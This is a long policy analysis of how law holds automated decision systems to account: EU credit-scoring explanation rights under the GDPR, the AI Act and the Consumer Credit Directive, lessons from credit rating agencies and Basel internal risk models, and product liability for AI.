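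Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight employers say they give it, and putting every audit in one public repository. This would make it harder for employers to avoid an audit or hide a bad one. Some might still withhold results for fear of lawsuits, so the city would also have to make withholding an audit more expensive than publishing it. Covering age would require further legislation, as well as data that many employers do not collect from applicants.

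## Credit scoring: the AI Act, banking supervision and data protection

A New York City bias audit shows how a hiring tool treats groups of applicants, but it does not explain why a rejected applicant scored low. In the European Union, people refused a loan can ask for a reason under several laws. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on credit scoring largely settled who must give an explanation under data protection law and what it must contain.

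Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. The bank buys her credit score from a scoring agency, whose software gives her 54 points out of 100. The bank refuses her because its cut-off is 60. Software that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The agency is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency will check new scoring software itself, through internal control, and put the CE marking on it. That check will cover the software's data, documentation and accuracy, but not the bank's cut-off or its refusal.

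When the applicant asks the agency why she failed, it replies that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank replies that it followed the score and doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Until December 2023, both could argue that they owed her nothing more.

### How the CJEU closed the gap in *SCHUFA*

Article 22 of the GDPR in principle prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), an organisation that makes such a decision must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request. An applicant can therefore use these rights only against an organisation that has made such a decision.

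SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU.

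In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank would generally lack the information to do so.

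The ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). That title is slightly too broad, since the ruling covers scores on which the lender "draws strongly". The judges set no percentage threshold for this. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 60, the credit agency can hardly deny that its score determines the outcome. If loan officers approve 40 of the 100 after reading their payslips, the agency has a better argument that it does not. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but not at another.

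The ruling also made such scoring unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid authorisation, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores and not their creation. Scoring software could therefore meet every AI Act requirement and still produce scores that the GDPR prohibits.

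### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer identified as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the agency gave her indicated that her credit was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty.

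In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the agency had used one calculation for the phone operator and shown CK another, it had to explain the difference. People must be able to understand which of their data the agency used. A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this standard, because few people could follow it, and the complexity of the system does not excuse giving no explanation.

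An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose more, including its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not require this. It suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result.

An explanation of a credit score can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a car buyer scores 54 and the bank's cut-off is 60. The credit agency tells her that she would have scored 58 without a late phone bill, or 57 if she had not moved house twice. Neither change alone would have brought her to 60, so she may conclude that nothing would have helped. But if the effects add up, both changes together would have given her 61. The agency needs to know the bank's cut-off to find the combinations that matter. A good explanation can also expose an error,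 such as a late bill that belonged to someone with the same name.

If an agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Referring the information to an authority or court is a sensible compromise, because an official can compare the explanation with a formula that the applicant never sees, but it works only if the applicant pursues the matter and the authority has staff who can make the comparison. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour.

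### The applicant's rights side by side

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026 and gives borrowers a right to human review. The table compares this right with those in the GDPR and the AI Act.

| Right | Who must answer | When it applies | What the applicant can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be the agency | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | An explanation of how the system used the applicant's data |
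| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation | The same kind of decision | Protection from the decision unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, at least human intervention and a chance to contest it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, with a significant effect that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
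| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond, and human review of the assessment and the decision |

For an ordinary borrower, the Consumer Credit Directive is probably the most useful of these laws. It applies even if a loan officer made the final decision, so the borrower does not have to prove how strongly the bank relied on the score. She can also turn to the bank she already knows. However, a directive works through national law, so in a country that has not yet implemented it, she generally cannot rely on it directly against a private bank.

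None of these laws guarantees her the loan. A reviewer who sees only the 54 points will probably confirm the refusal. For the review to be useful, the reviewer also needs her payslips, the agency's explanation and the authority to depart from the score.

The directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone subscription is not consumer credit. It also does not protect a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van, because a person borrowing for business is not a consumer. Article 86 could help both if the software counts as AI. A points table whose rules people wrote entirely by hand does not count as AI, but the GDPR applies to the personal data in it.

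Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it depends on identifying a deployer. If the agency runs the software itself and sends the bank only a number, the bank may argue that it never used an AI system. The agency would then be the deployer, but it did not decide on the loan. This reading would recreate under the AI Act the gap that *SCHUFA* closed under the GDPR. A court could avoid that result by treating the bank as using the system through the agency.

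France proposed limiting what an Article 86 explanation has to cover, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' comments on the draft 2026 amendment. Under the recital France proposed, the deployer would explain the respective roles of software and people but not the system's internal functioning. France feared that a broader duty would burden providers without benefiting the people concerned. But an applicant who learns only that software produced a score and an employee approved the refusal still doesn't know what counted against them, such as a late phone bill, even if few borrowers would benefit from a description of a neural network.

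### Whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the AI Act. The provisions that legislators postponed are in Chapter III, and Article 86 is not. One could argue that a bank has had to explain its decisions since August, because credit-scoring systems are already listed in Annex III and a bank does not need the missing technical standards to tell a customer why it refused her credit.

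The argument that Article 86 does not yet cover credit scoring is probably stronger. Article 86 concerns "high-risk" systems, and Article 6 makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. The draft that member states discussed in February included the section containing Article 6 in the postponement to 2 December 2027. On that reading, no credit scoring system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Until that date, banks also have no right under the AI Act to the instructions and technical information that providers of high-risk systems must supply, which would make some explanations difficult to give.

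A court might still decide otherwise. The ruling would matter little to most borrowers, because they can use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive instead. It would matter more to the plumber with the van if a loan officer made the decision and the score was only one factor.

The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market could delay the right to an explanation much longer, because it covers deployers as well as providers. A scoring system launched in November 2027 could remain exempt from Article 86 for years. A significant design change would end the exemption, but it is unclear whether agencies' regular model updates would qualify.

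### Banking rules that replace AI Act duties

In September 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes guidance and technical rules for bank supervision, reported that 92 per cent of EU banks were deploying AI (*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector*, 2025). That figure covers all uses, including ones far less sensitive than credit scoring.

Banks already have to follow rules on governance, record-keeping and risk control, so legislators let them meet several AI Act duties by complying with those rules. A bank that develops its own scoring system meets most of the duty to have a quality management system by following the governance rules in financial services law. It must separately meet the AI Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. A bank that only uses a system can meet its duty to monitor it by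 following the same governance rules, and can keep the system's logs with its other records.

Banks must still meet the other duties of deployers, including human oversight. A bank that uses high-risk credit-scoring software must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which most private employers that use hiring software do not have to do.

Financial supervisors will normally enforce the AI Act when banks use high-risk systems in direct connection with financial services. They know how banks work and already inspect them. But a scoring agency is usually not a bank, so the deeming rules and this arrangement may not cover it. The car buyer's refusal could then involve a financial supervisor for the bank, a general market surveillance authority for the agency, and a data protection authority for the score.

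### The EBA's finding of no significant contradictions

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. The law firm adds that the EBA, and the European Parliament in a resolution four days later, emphasised proportionate implementation without unnecessary burdens.

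Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* describes how the EBA matched AI Act duties with existing ones. Monitoring an AI system complements the duty to identify and manage risks under the Capital Requirements Directive. Keeping logs complements the record-keeping rules for banks and payment firms. Reporting AI incidents complements the duty to report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

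The duties in these pairs are compatible, but they do not cover the same events. If a scoring system crashes for a day, the bank may have to report a major computer incident. If the system runs without faults but unlawfully disadvantages an ethnic minority, there is no computer failure to report, though the provider must still report the breach under the AI Act, as with medical devices.

The finding also does not settle whether an agency has a valid exception under Article 22, because the EBA compared the AI Act with financial law and not with the GDPR. In Recital 4 of the 2026 amendment, European Union legislators call on authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" when they apply overlapping laws. As with hiring software, compatible laws can still cause problems if the authorities that enforce them disagree.

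### When a model is sound for the bank and unfair to the borrower

Much of banking law protects banks' solvency. Supervisors check whether a bank predicts its losses correctly and can absorb them. Borrowers benefit from stable banks, but a bank can remain solvent while refusing people who would have repaid.

In an invented example, 200 applicants have recently moved to the country and have short credit histories. Of these, 120 have always paid their rent on time and have a 2 per cent risk of default. The other 80 have a 17 per cent risk. The scoring agency has no rent records, so it gives all 200 the group's average risk of 8 per cent.

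The bank earns 100 euros on each loan that a customer repays and loses 2,000 euros on each default. At an 8 per cent risk of default, it expects to lose 68 euros per loan (0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 2,000), so it refuses all 200 applicants. If it could identify the 120 reliable ones, it would expect to earn 58 euros on each, or 6,960 euros in total. But checking the rent records costs 50 euros per applicant, or 10,000 euros for all 200. The bank is therefore better off refusing everyone, even though about 118 of the 120 reliable applicants would have repaid.

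A supervisor who compares predicted with actual defaults will find nothing wrong, because 8 per cent is the correct average. Ordinary monitoring will not reveal the problem either, because the bank sees repayments only from customers it lends to and never learns that it refused good borrowers. If the bank meets its AI Act monitoring duty through governance rules concerned mainly with losses, the deeming rule leaves a gap even though the two laws do not contradict each other.

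Under EBA guidelines on lending, banks should look for bias in automated models, and a supervisor could insist that monitoring include refused applicants. Consumer credit law requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest. This requirement is mainly meant to stop people from borrowing more than they can repay, so it gives a cautious bank another reason to refuse credit.

The duties that banking rules do not replace offer more protection. The agency must check its data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and may need sensitive data to do so. In its impact assessment, the bank must consider which groups its use of the system could harm, such as newcomers with short credit histories. If most of these newcomers belong to ethnic minorities, discrimination law may also require the bank to justify the practice, and saving 50 euros per applicant might not be enough.

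Human review helps individuals more than it corrects the model. An applicant who shows the reviewer two years of rent payments may get the loan. If only 10 of the 120 reliable applicants ask for a review, the other 110 go without a loan. A bank that recorded why its reviewers overturned refusals could learn that rent records matter, and might persuade the agency to collect them.

### Which lenders count as financial institutions

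The deeming rules and the role of financial supervisors both depend on the term "financial institution". In its comments on the draft amendment, Ireland asked for a separate definition for the AI Act, which could be a list of financial laws like the list of product laws in Annex I. The recitals on definitions in the final amendment cover company size and safety components, but not financial institutions.

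The request was reasonable. A bank clearly qualifies, and a phone operator that checks a customer's credit probably does not. A company that lets online shoppers pay in instalments is harder to classify, since consumer credit law regulates it but many bank governance rules do not apply to it. All three could buy the same credit score. A narrow definition would require the instalment company to meet the AI Act's monitoring duty directly, while a broad one might let it claim that following its governance rules already meets that duty, even if those rules are much weaker than a bank's. A list would at least clarify who can use the deeming rules, though legislators would have to update it as financial law changed.

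Ireland also asked who would supervise a credit scoring system built on a generative AI model when the same provider supplies both. Financial supervisors could claim the role under Article 74, but the draft Article 75 gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive powers over such systems. Germany opposed displacing financial supervisors and wanted credit scoring exempted from the AI Office's powers. It also asked legislators to state in Annex III, not only in a recital, that models for calculating banks' capital requirements are not high-risk. The Netherlands warned of a gap if the AI Office declined to pursue a case and national authorities had no power to step in.

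Recital 31 of the final amendment supports the German position on supervision. It states that national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervision, although the binding exceptions are in Article 75. Recital 34 partly addresses the Dutch concern. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office may supervise, the Office should reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses. If it does refuse, the national authority still cannot act on the system.

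## Credit ratings and banks' own risk models: when financial rules relied on private judgement

Financial supervisors will normally enforce the AI Act when banks use high-risk credit scoring, and they have long relied on others' assessments. For decades, US rules treated a bond as safe if a private rating agency gave it a high grade. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, supervisors also let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. Bond issuers chose and paid the rating agencies, much as manufacturers choose and pay notified bodies. Banks that used their own models assessed themselves, as most providers of high-risk AI will, though the banks first needed a supervisor's approval.

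In both cases the assessment determined how much capital a bank needed. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators multiply each loan or security by a risk weight, add up the results (the bank's risk-weighted assets) and require capital of at least 8 per cent of the total. Loans of $100 million with a risk weight of 100 per cent need $8 million of capital, while the same amount of safer loans with a weight of 50 per cent needs $4 million.

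### How a triple-A grade acquired legal force

In 1936 US bank supervisors barred banks from buying bonds that the leading rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, created an official category of agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. The economist Lawrence White told a Senate committee that rules of this kind gave the agencies' judgements "the force of law". The category also kept competitors out, and at the end of 2000 its only members were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

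A 2001 US rule tied the capital a bank needed for mortgage securities to their credit rating. For $100 million of these securities, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital if they had one of the two highest ratings, $8 million if they were rated BBB and $16 million if BB. Ordinary home loans of the same value required $4 million. A bank could therefore cut its required capital by more than half by selling its mortgages and buying triple-A securities backed by similar ones.

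Banks made triple-A securities from risky mortgages by deciding in advance which investors would lose money first. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of mortgages and sells claims on the repayments in slices. Investors in the bottom slices bear the first $20 million of losses, so the top $80 million slice loses money only if losses exceed that amount. If half the borrowers default and the lender recovers half of what they owe, losses reach $25 million and the top slice loses $5 million. Whether the top slice deserved a triple-A rating therefore depended on how likely many borrowers were to default together.

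The lower slices were harder to sell. The final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, explains that banks found a new buyer for them, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO bought lower slices from many pools and divided the repayments again, and much of the resulting debt also received a triple-A grade. In theory, this worked if the pools failed independently, but when house prices fell across the country, the lower slices of many pools failed at once.

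The agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but from about 1970 they charged issuers instead, partly because investors could easily pass ratings on. Issuers that needed a high rating to reach regulated buyers had a strong incentive to pay, and could take their next deal to a more generous agency. Between 2002 and 2007, the three largest agencies increased their combined annual revenue from under $3 billion to over $6 billion, mostly by rating complex products, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

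Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Some investors in downgraded securities still got all their money back. But because the rules tied capital requirements to ratings, the downgrade itself harmed banks that held the securities. A bank whose $100 million of securities fell from triple-A to BB needed ten times as much capital against them, at a time when few investors wanted to supply any.

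### Partnoy's "regulatory licence"

Eight years before the crisis, Partnoy (1999) argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* that once a rule gives privileges to highly rated bonds, a rating agency sells a "regulatory licence", a permission that has value even if the grade contains no information. He rejected the usual defence of rating agencies, which was that an agency with a reputation for bad grades would lose investors' trust and issuers would stop paying for its opinion.

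The 2001 rule allows a rough estimate of what such a licence was worth. A bank holding $100 million of securities needed $6.4 million less capital if they were rated triple-A instead of BBB. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money (an assumed figure), the higher grade saves it $640,000 a year. That saving means the bank will pay more for the securities, and the issuer can share the gain with the agency, even if none of them believes the grade is right.

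Partnoy later compared the stock market's valuation of Moody's with that of financial publishers, reasoning that the valuations should be similar if Moody's only sold information. The comparison suggests that Moody's sold something more valuable, though a business with only two large competitors can also charge high prices without help from regulation. Varma, in *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*, agreed that regulators should stop using ratings but doubted Partnoy's claim that CDOs existed to exploit the agencies' mistakes. He expected the practice to be temporary because competition between the agencies would produce better models, but competition for issuers' fees did little to improve the ratings.

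Still, regulatory requirements cannot explain all the demand for ratings. Moody's sold bond ratings for years before any US rule required them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also described foreign investors who wanted something almost as safe as US government debt but with a slightly higher return, and found triple-A mortgage securities. Some of them needed the triple-A rating to satisfy their own regulators, but others apparently believed the rating was accurate.

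The difference matters for any certificate. An investor who believes an inflated grade has false assurance and might decide differently with better information. But an investor who only needs the grade to satisfy a rule may already suspect that it is wrong and buy anyway. Publishing the agencies' error rates would do little to stop the second investor, so the remedy has to change what the grade allows investors to buy.

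### What the Dodd-Frank Act removed

Congress largely accepted Partnoy's diagnosis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 deleted references to ratings from several federal statutes. Section 939A also ordered federal agencies to find every rule that relied on ratings, remove the reference and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. For mortgage securities and similar products, bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula in 2013. They kept the 100 per cent weight that already applied to most loans to companies regardless of rating.

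Legal reliance on ratings therefore fell sharply in US federal rules, but reliance overall fell much less. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A did not bind, still use ratings for many bonds, and pension funds and asset managers write minimum grades into their investment policies. Outside the United States, the Basel rules still allow external ratings to determine some risk weights. Issuers also still pay for ratings, perhaps because investors value the information or because enough rules and contracts still require a grade. These two explanations are hard to separate.

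Dodd-Frank also left the agencies' business model mostly alone, doing little about the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay for their ratings (Insurance Journal, 2011). A Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, and a paper for the Manhattan Institute proposed penalties linked to the agencies' fees. These proposals would keep ratings in the rules but discourage agencies from inflating them, which is attractive if removing ratings from the rules would be worse.

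Flawed ratings may be better than none. *Ratings Reform* (2014) describes the choice between repairing ratings and abandoning them as a dilemma, because a fund under pressure to earn more than its competitors may take excessive risks if no outsider assesses its investments. The flat 100 per cent risk weight has a similar drawback. A bank needs the same capital to lend to a solid company as to one close to failure, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer the solid one.

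### How a lower estimate reduces a bank's capital

Basel II was meant to solve that problem by making capital depend on risk. A bank with approval for the internal ratings-based approach sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates each grade's probability of default, the share of its borrowers expected to default within a year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose on a defaulted loan. A formula set by the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the agreements, turns these estimates into a capital requirement.

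The formula estimates losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The table shows the results for €100 million of loans to large companies, assuming that the loans run for two and a half years and that the bank loses 45 per cent of the amount owed when a borrower defaults.

| Step | Estimated default rate 1% | Estimated default rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
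| Defaults beyond the expected rate | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Loss on those defaults, at 45% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Capital after the adjustment for the loans' length | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Capital required | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |

Halving the estimate cuts the capital by about a quarter, which is justified if the lower estimate is right. If it is wrong, the bank holds €1.8 million less than it should under the formula, and neither depositors nor other banks can see the error in its published capital ratio.

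The same formula is also the best argument for internal models. If two portfolios of €100 million have true default rates of 0.25 per cent and 3 per cent, a flat weight of 100 per cent requires €8 million of capital for each. The formula requires about €4 million for the first and €10.3 million for the second. Under the flat rule, a bank that wants a higher return on its capital will choose the riskier loans, which pay more interest. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, add that internal models encourage banks to build good systems for measuring risk, although they mainly defend limits on the models.

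### What happened to German banks' estimates

Germany introduced the new rules in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Banks that chose internal models switched one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve the model for each. For several years, a bank could have some company loans under its own model and others under the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the risk weights. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this staggered introduction to compare loans in the same bank, and loans by different banks to the same company.

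The comparison helps rule out bad luck as the only explanation for the errors. Defaults rose almost everywhere during the crisis, so a model from 2007 could have missed the increase without any manipulation. But the crisis also affected loans still under the standardised approach, so bad luck alone should have made the bank's estimates similarly wrong for both groups.

Banks' estimates of default rates for loans under the standardised approach, where the estimates had no effect on capital, roughly matched later defaults. For loans under the internal models, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than predicted, according to the 2014 working paper by Behn and colleagues. If a bank predicts a default rate of 1 per cent and the actual rate is 2 per cent, it holds €7.4 million of capital per €100 million of loans when the formula would require about €9.2 million.

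The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated. This finding is the most damaging because it suggests that the loan officers knew more about the risk than the regulatory model showed. Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it. A careless modeller would err in both directions and have no reason to make larger errors where they saved more capital.

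Banks and their supervisors planned the order in which portfolios moved, so it was not random, and banks may have started with loans that differed in ways the data do not show. Comparing loans to the same company reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a bank can lend to one company on very different terms. The study also covers only one country, in an unusually bad period for borrowers.

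Large banks gained most from the reform. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded lending at the expense of smaller banks that could not afford to build models. In a summary of an earlier version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the three economists concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their evidence is good reason to distrust the estimates of that period, but it supports flat weights less strongly because the study did not test how much extra risk banks take when they must hold the same capital against every borrower.

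### The same borrowers at 32 banks

In 2013 the Basel Committee compared banks' risk models without waiting for borrowers to default. It gave 32 large international banks from 13 jurisdictions the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies, and asked each for its risk estimates. Because the borrowers were the same, any differences in the estimates had to come from the banks' methods or their supervisors' practices.

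The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. In Arnal and Lannoo's summary, if a bank started with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, these differences would move the ratio by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by up to two for the outliers. A bank with €10 billion of capital would report a ratio of 12 per cent if its model gave risk-weighted assets of about €83 billion, and 8 per cent if it gave €125 billion.

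Most banks were fairly close, which is a point in favour of the models. But supervisors had also approved the outliers' models, and investors could not identify those banks from published ratios. The exercise also could not show which estimates were right. Governments and large banks rarely default, so a bank has little default data on them, and its modelling choices affect the result more.

In response, the Committee agreed an output floor in 2017. A bank may still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standardised approach would give. In the Committee's example, a bank's risk-weighted assets are 76 under its own models and 140 under the standardised approach. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, so the bank must use that figure instead of 76. With required capital set at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises from 6.1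 to 8.1, compared with 11.2 under the standardised approach alone.

The floor limits how much undetected errors in a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement, which is useful when supervisors cannot be sure of finding them. However, a bank with exceptionally safe loans may have to hold more capital than those loans require. Once the floor applies, the bank can also replace those loans with riskier ones in the same standardised category without needing more capital, until the requirement calculated by its own models rises above the floor.

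Jurisdictions are introducing the floor at different speeds. In the EU it is 55 per cent in 2026 and rises in steps to 72.5 per cent in 2030. Some loans to unrated companies receive special treatment until the end of 2032, which the Commission could extend by up to four years. The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026, according to Eurofi (2026), a European forum on financial regulation. KPMG reports that they apply from 1 January 2027, with a phase-in ending in 2030.

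The United States proposed a different solution in March 2026. According to the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, the proposal would remove internal models from the credit risk rules. Large banks would also no longer have to calculate their capital in two ways and meet the stricter result, so the credit risk rules would not need a general 72.5 per cent floor. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

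The EU may weaken its floor. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), a policy paper from July, argues that the EU could take more account of its own circumstances when it adopts international standards. The law firm Arthur Cox expects proposals on the floor and its temporary exceptions. A senior French supervisor wants to reform the floor, arguing that repairs to the models have already dealt with the unexplained variation (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Finnish and Dutch supervisors have resisted the push for lower capital requirements (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*).

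Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank examined approved models across the euro area, made more than 5,000 findings and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent on the models it reviewed. The French argument is that these corrections make the floor less necessary. But supervisors had already approved these models once, and Arnal and Lannoo write that material variation persisted even after the review. The floor seems worth keeping because it does not depend on supervisors re-examining the models.

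### How American banks are supposed to check their models

A supervisor that relies on banks' models also wants banks to test them. The main American text was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued in April 2011. It described validation as a continuing process with three parts:

- Validators examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose.
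- The bank monitors the model in use, to see whether new products, customers or market conditions have made it unreliable.
- In outcomes analysis, the bank compares predictions with what happened.

SR 11-7 also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough authority to get it changed. The need for authority is easy to neglect. If a validator finds that a model understates defaults, the bank needs more capital, and senior managers may not welcome that finding.

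On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts and effective challenge but is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It "does not set forth enforceable standards", and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. US supervisors therefore do not require validation in this form, and a bank's statement that it follows the guidance is not evidence that a supervisor has checked.

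The new text excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It still covers other AI models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The exclusion is understandable in a text built around numerical estimates, but it leaves banks with less specific advice on the systems they know least about.

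### Counting defaults and counting AI harms

Outcomes analysis works well for ordinary loans because banks record the date and amount of each default. If a model predicts a 1 per cent annual default rate for 10,000 loans, the bank should see about 100 defaults a year. Seeing 200 in a recession may be bad luck, but 200 in each of four ordinary years would show that the model is wrong, even if its validators thought it was well designed.

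Even in banking, this fails when defaults are rare. Suppose a bank has 100 loans to governments and reports an annual default rate of 0.1 per cent when the true rate is twice that. Over ten years it should expect two defaults, but it has about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none, in which case its record would not expose the error.

Many AI harms are harder still to count. If hiring software rejects someone who would have done the job well, the employer never sees that person work, so it records no mistake. Banks also can't tell whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, but they do eventually learn whether the borrowers they accepted repay. The logs that the AI Act requires will record what a system did, but not which rejections were wrong.

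The analogy with banking is therefore much closer for some AI systems than for others. A factory can count the times a robot hit someone. A hospital learns which patients developed sepsis, so researchers in Michigan could test Epic's first model. For systems like these, an authority could require something like outcomes analysis and expect useful results within a few years. For hiring or exam scoring, it will have to rely more on tests before use.

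Banks and AI providers also have different incentives. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so it has a reason to know the true figure even while reporting a lower one. Much of the harm from a bad hiring tool falls on applicants, who are not the provider's customers, so the provider may never find out how bad its product is. But German banks' interest rates suggest a check that could also work for AI. An authority could compare the error rates in a provider's technical documentation with those its engineers use to decide what to fix.

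In the German results, underreporting was greatest where it saved the most capital, which suggests looking first at where AI providers have the most to gain. Under the AI Act, a provider saves the most by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, because the full requirements then do not apply. No comparable study of AI providers exists yet, but these conclusions deserve at least as much scrutiny as the assessments of providers that accept the high-risk label.

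The Basel Committee's comparison may be the easiest part of the banking experience to copy, because it needs no record of past harm. An authority could give every hiring program the same 1,000 fictitious CVs for the same vacancy. If most programs shortlisted men and women at similar rates and one shortlisted half as many women, the authority could ask its provider to explain the difference. Article 15 of the AI Act tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but does not oblige providers to run a common test. The CVs would have to change each time, or providers would train their programs to pass. Similar results would also prove little if the programs had all learned from similar hiring decisions, just as a mortgage security was not safe because several agencies had graded it triple-A.

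## Compensation after harm: what a certificate is worth in court

The AI Act gives people harmed by a bad AI system no right to compensation. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, argues that authorities can fine a provider for breaking it without the victim receiving anything, according to an interview summarised in Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). Victims have to sue under other laws, which treat physical injury very differently from lost money.

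These two hypothetical cases are set in 2029, when all the AI Act's rules should be in force. In the first, a hospital scans the claimant's chest, and a certified program fails to mark a tumour. The radiologist accepts the all-clear, and by the time another doctor finds the tumour eight months later, it has spread. In the second, the claimant asks her bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. A scoring agency's CE-marked software gives her 54 points, partly because the agency has added someone else's late phone bill to her file. The bank's cut-off is 60, so it refuses. She borrows the money elsewhere for four years at 11 per cent interest instead of 6, which costs her about 900 euros more.

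### The patient's claim against the manufacturer

The patient can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

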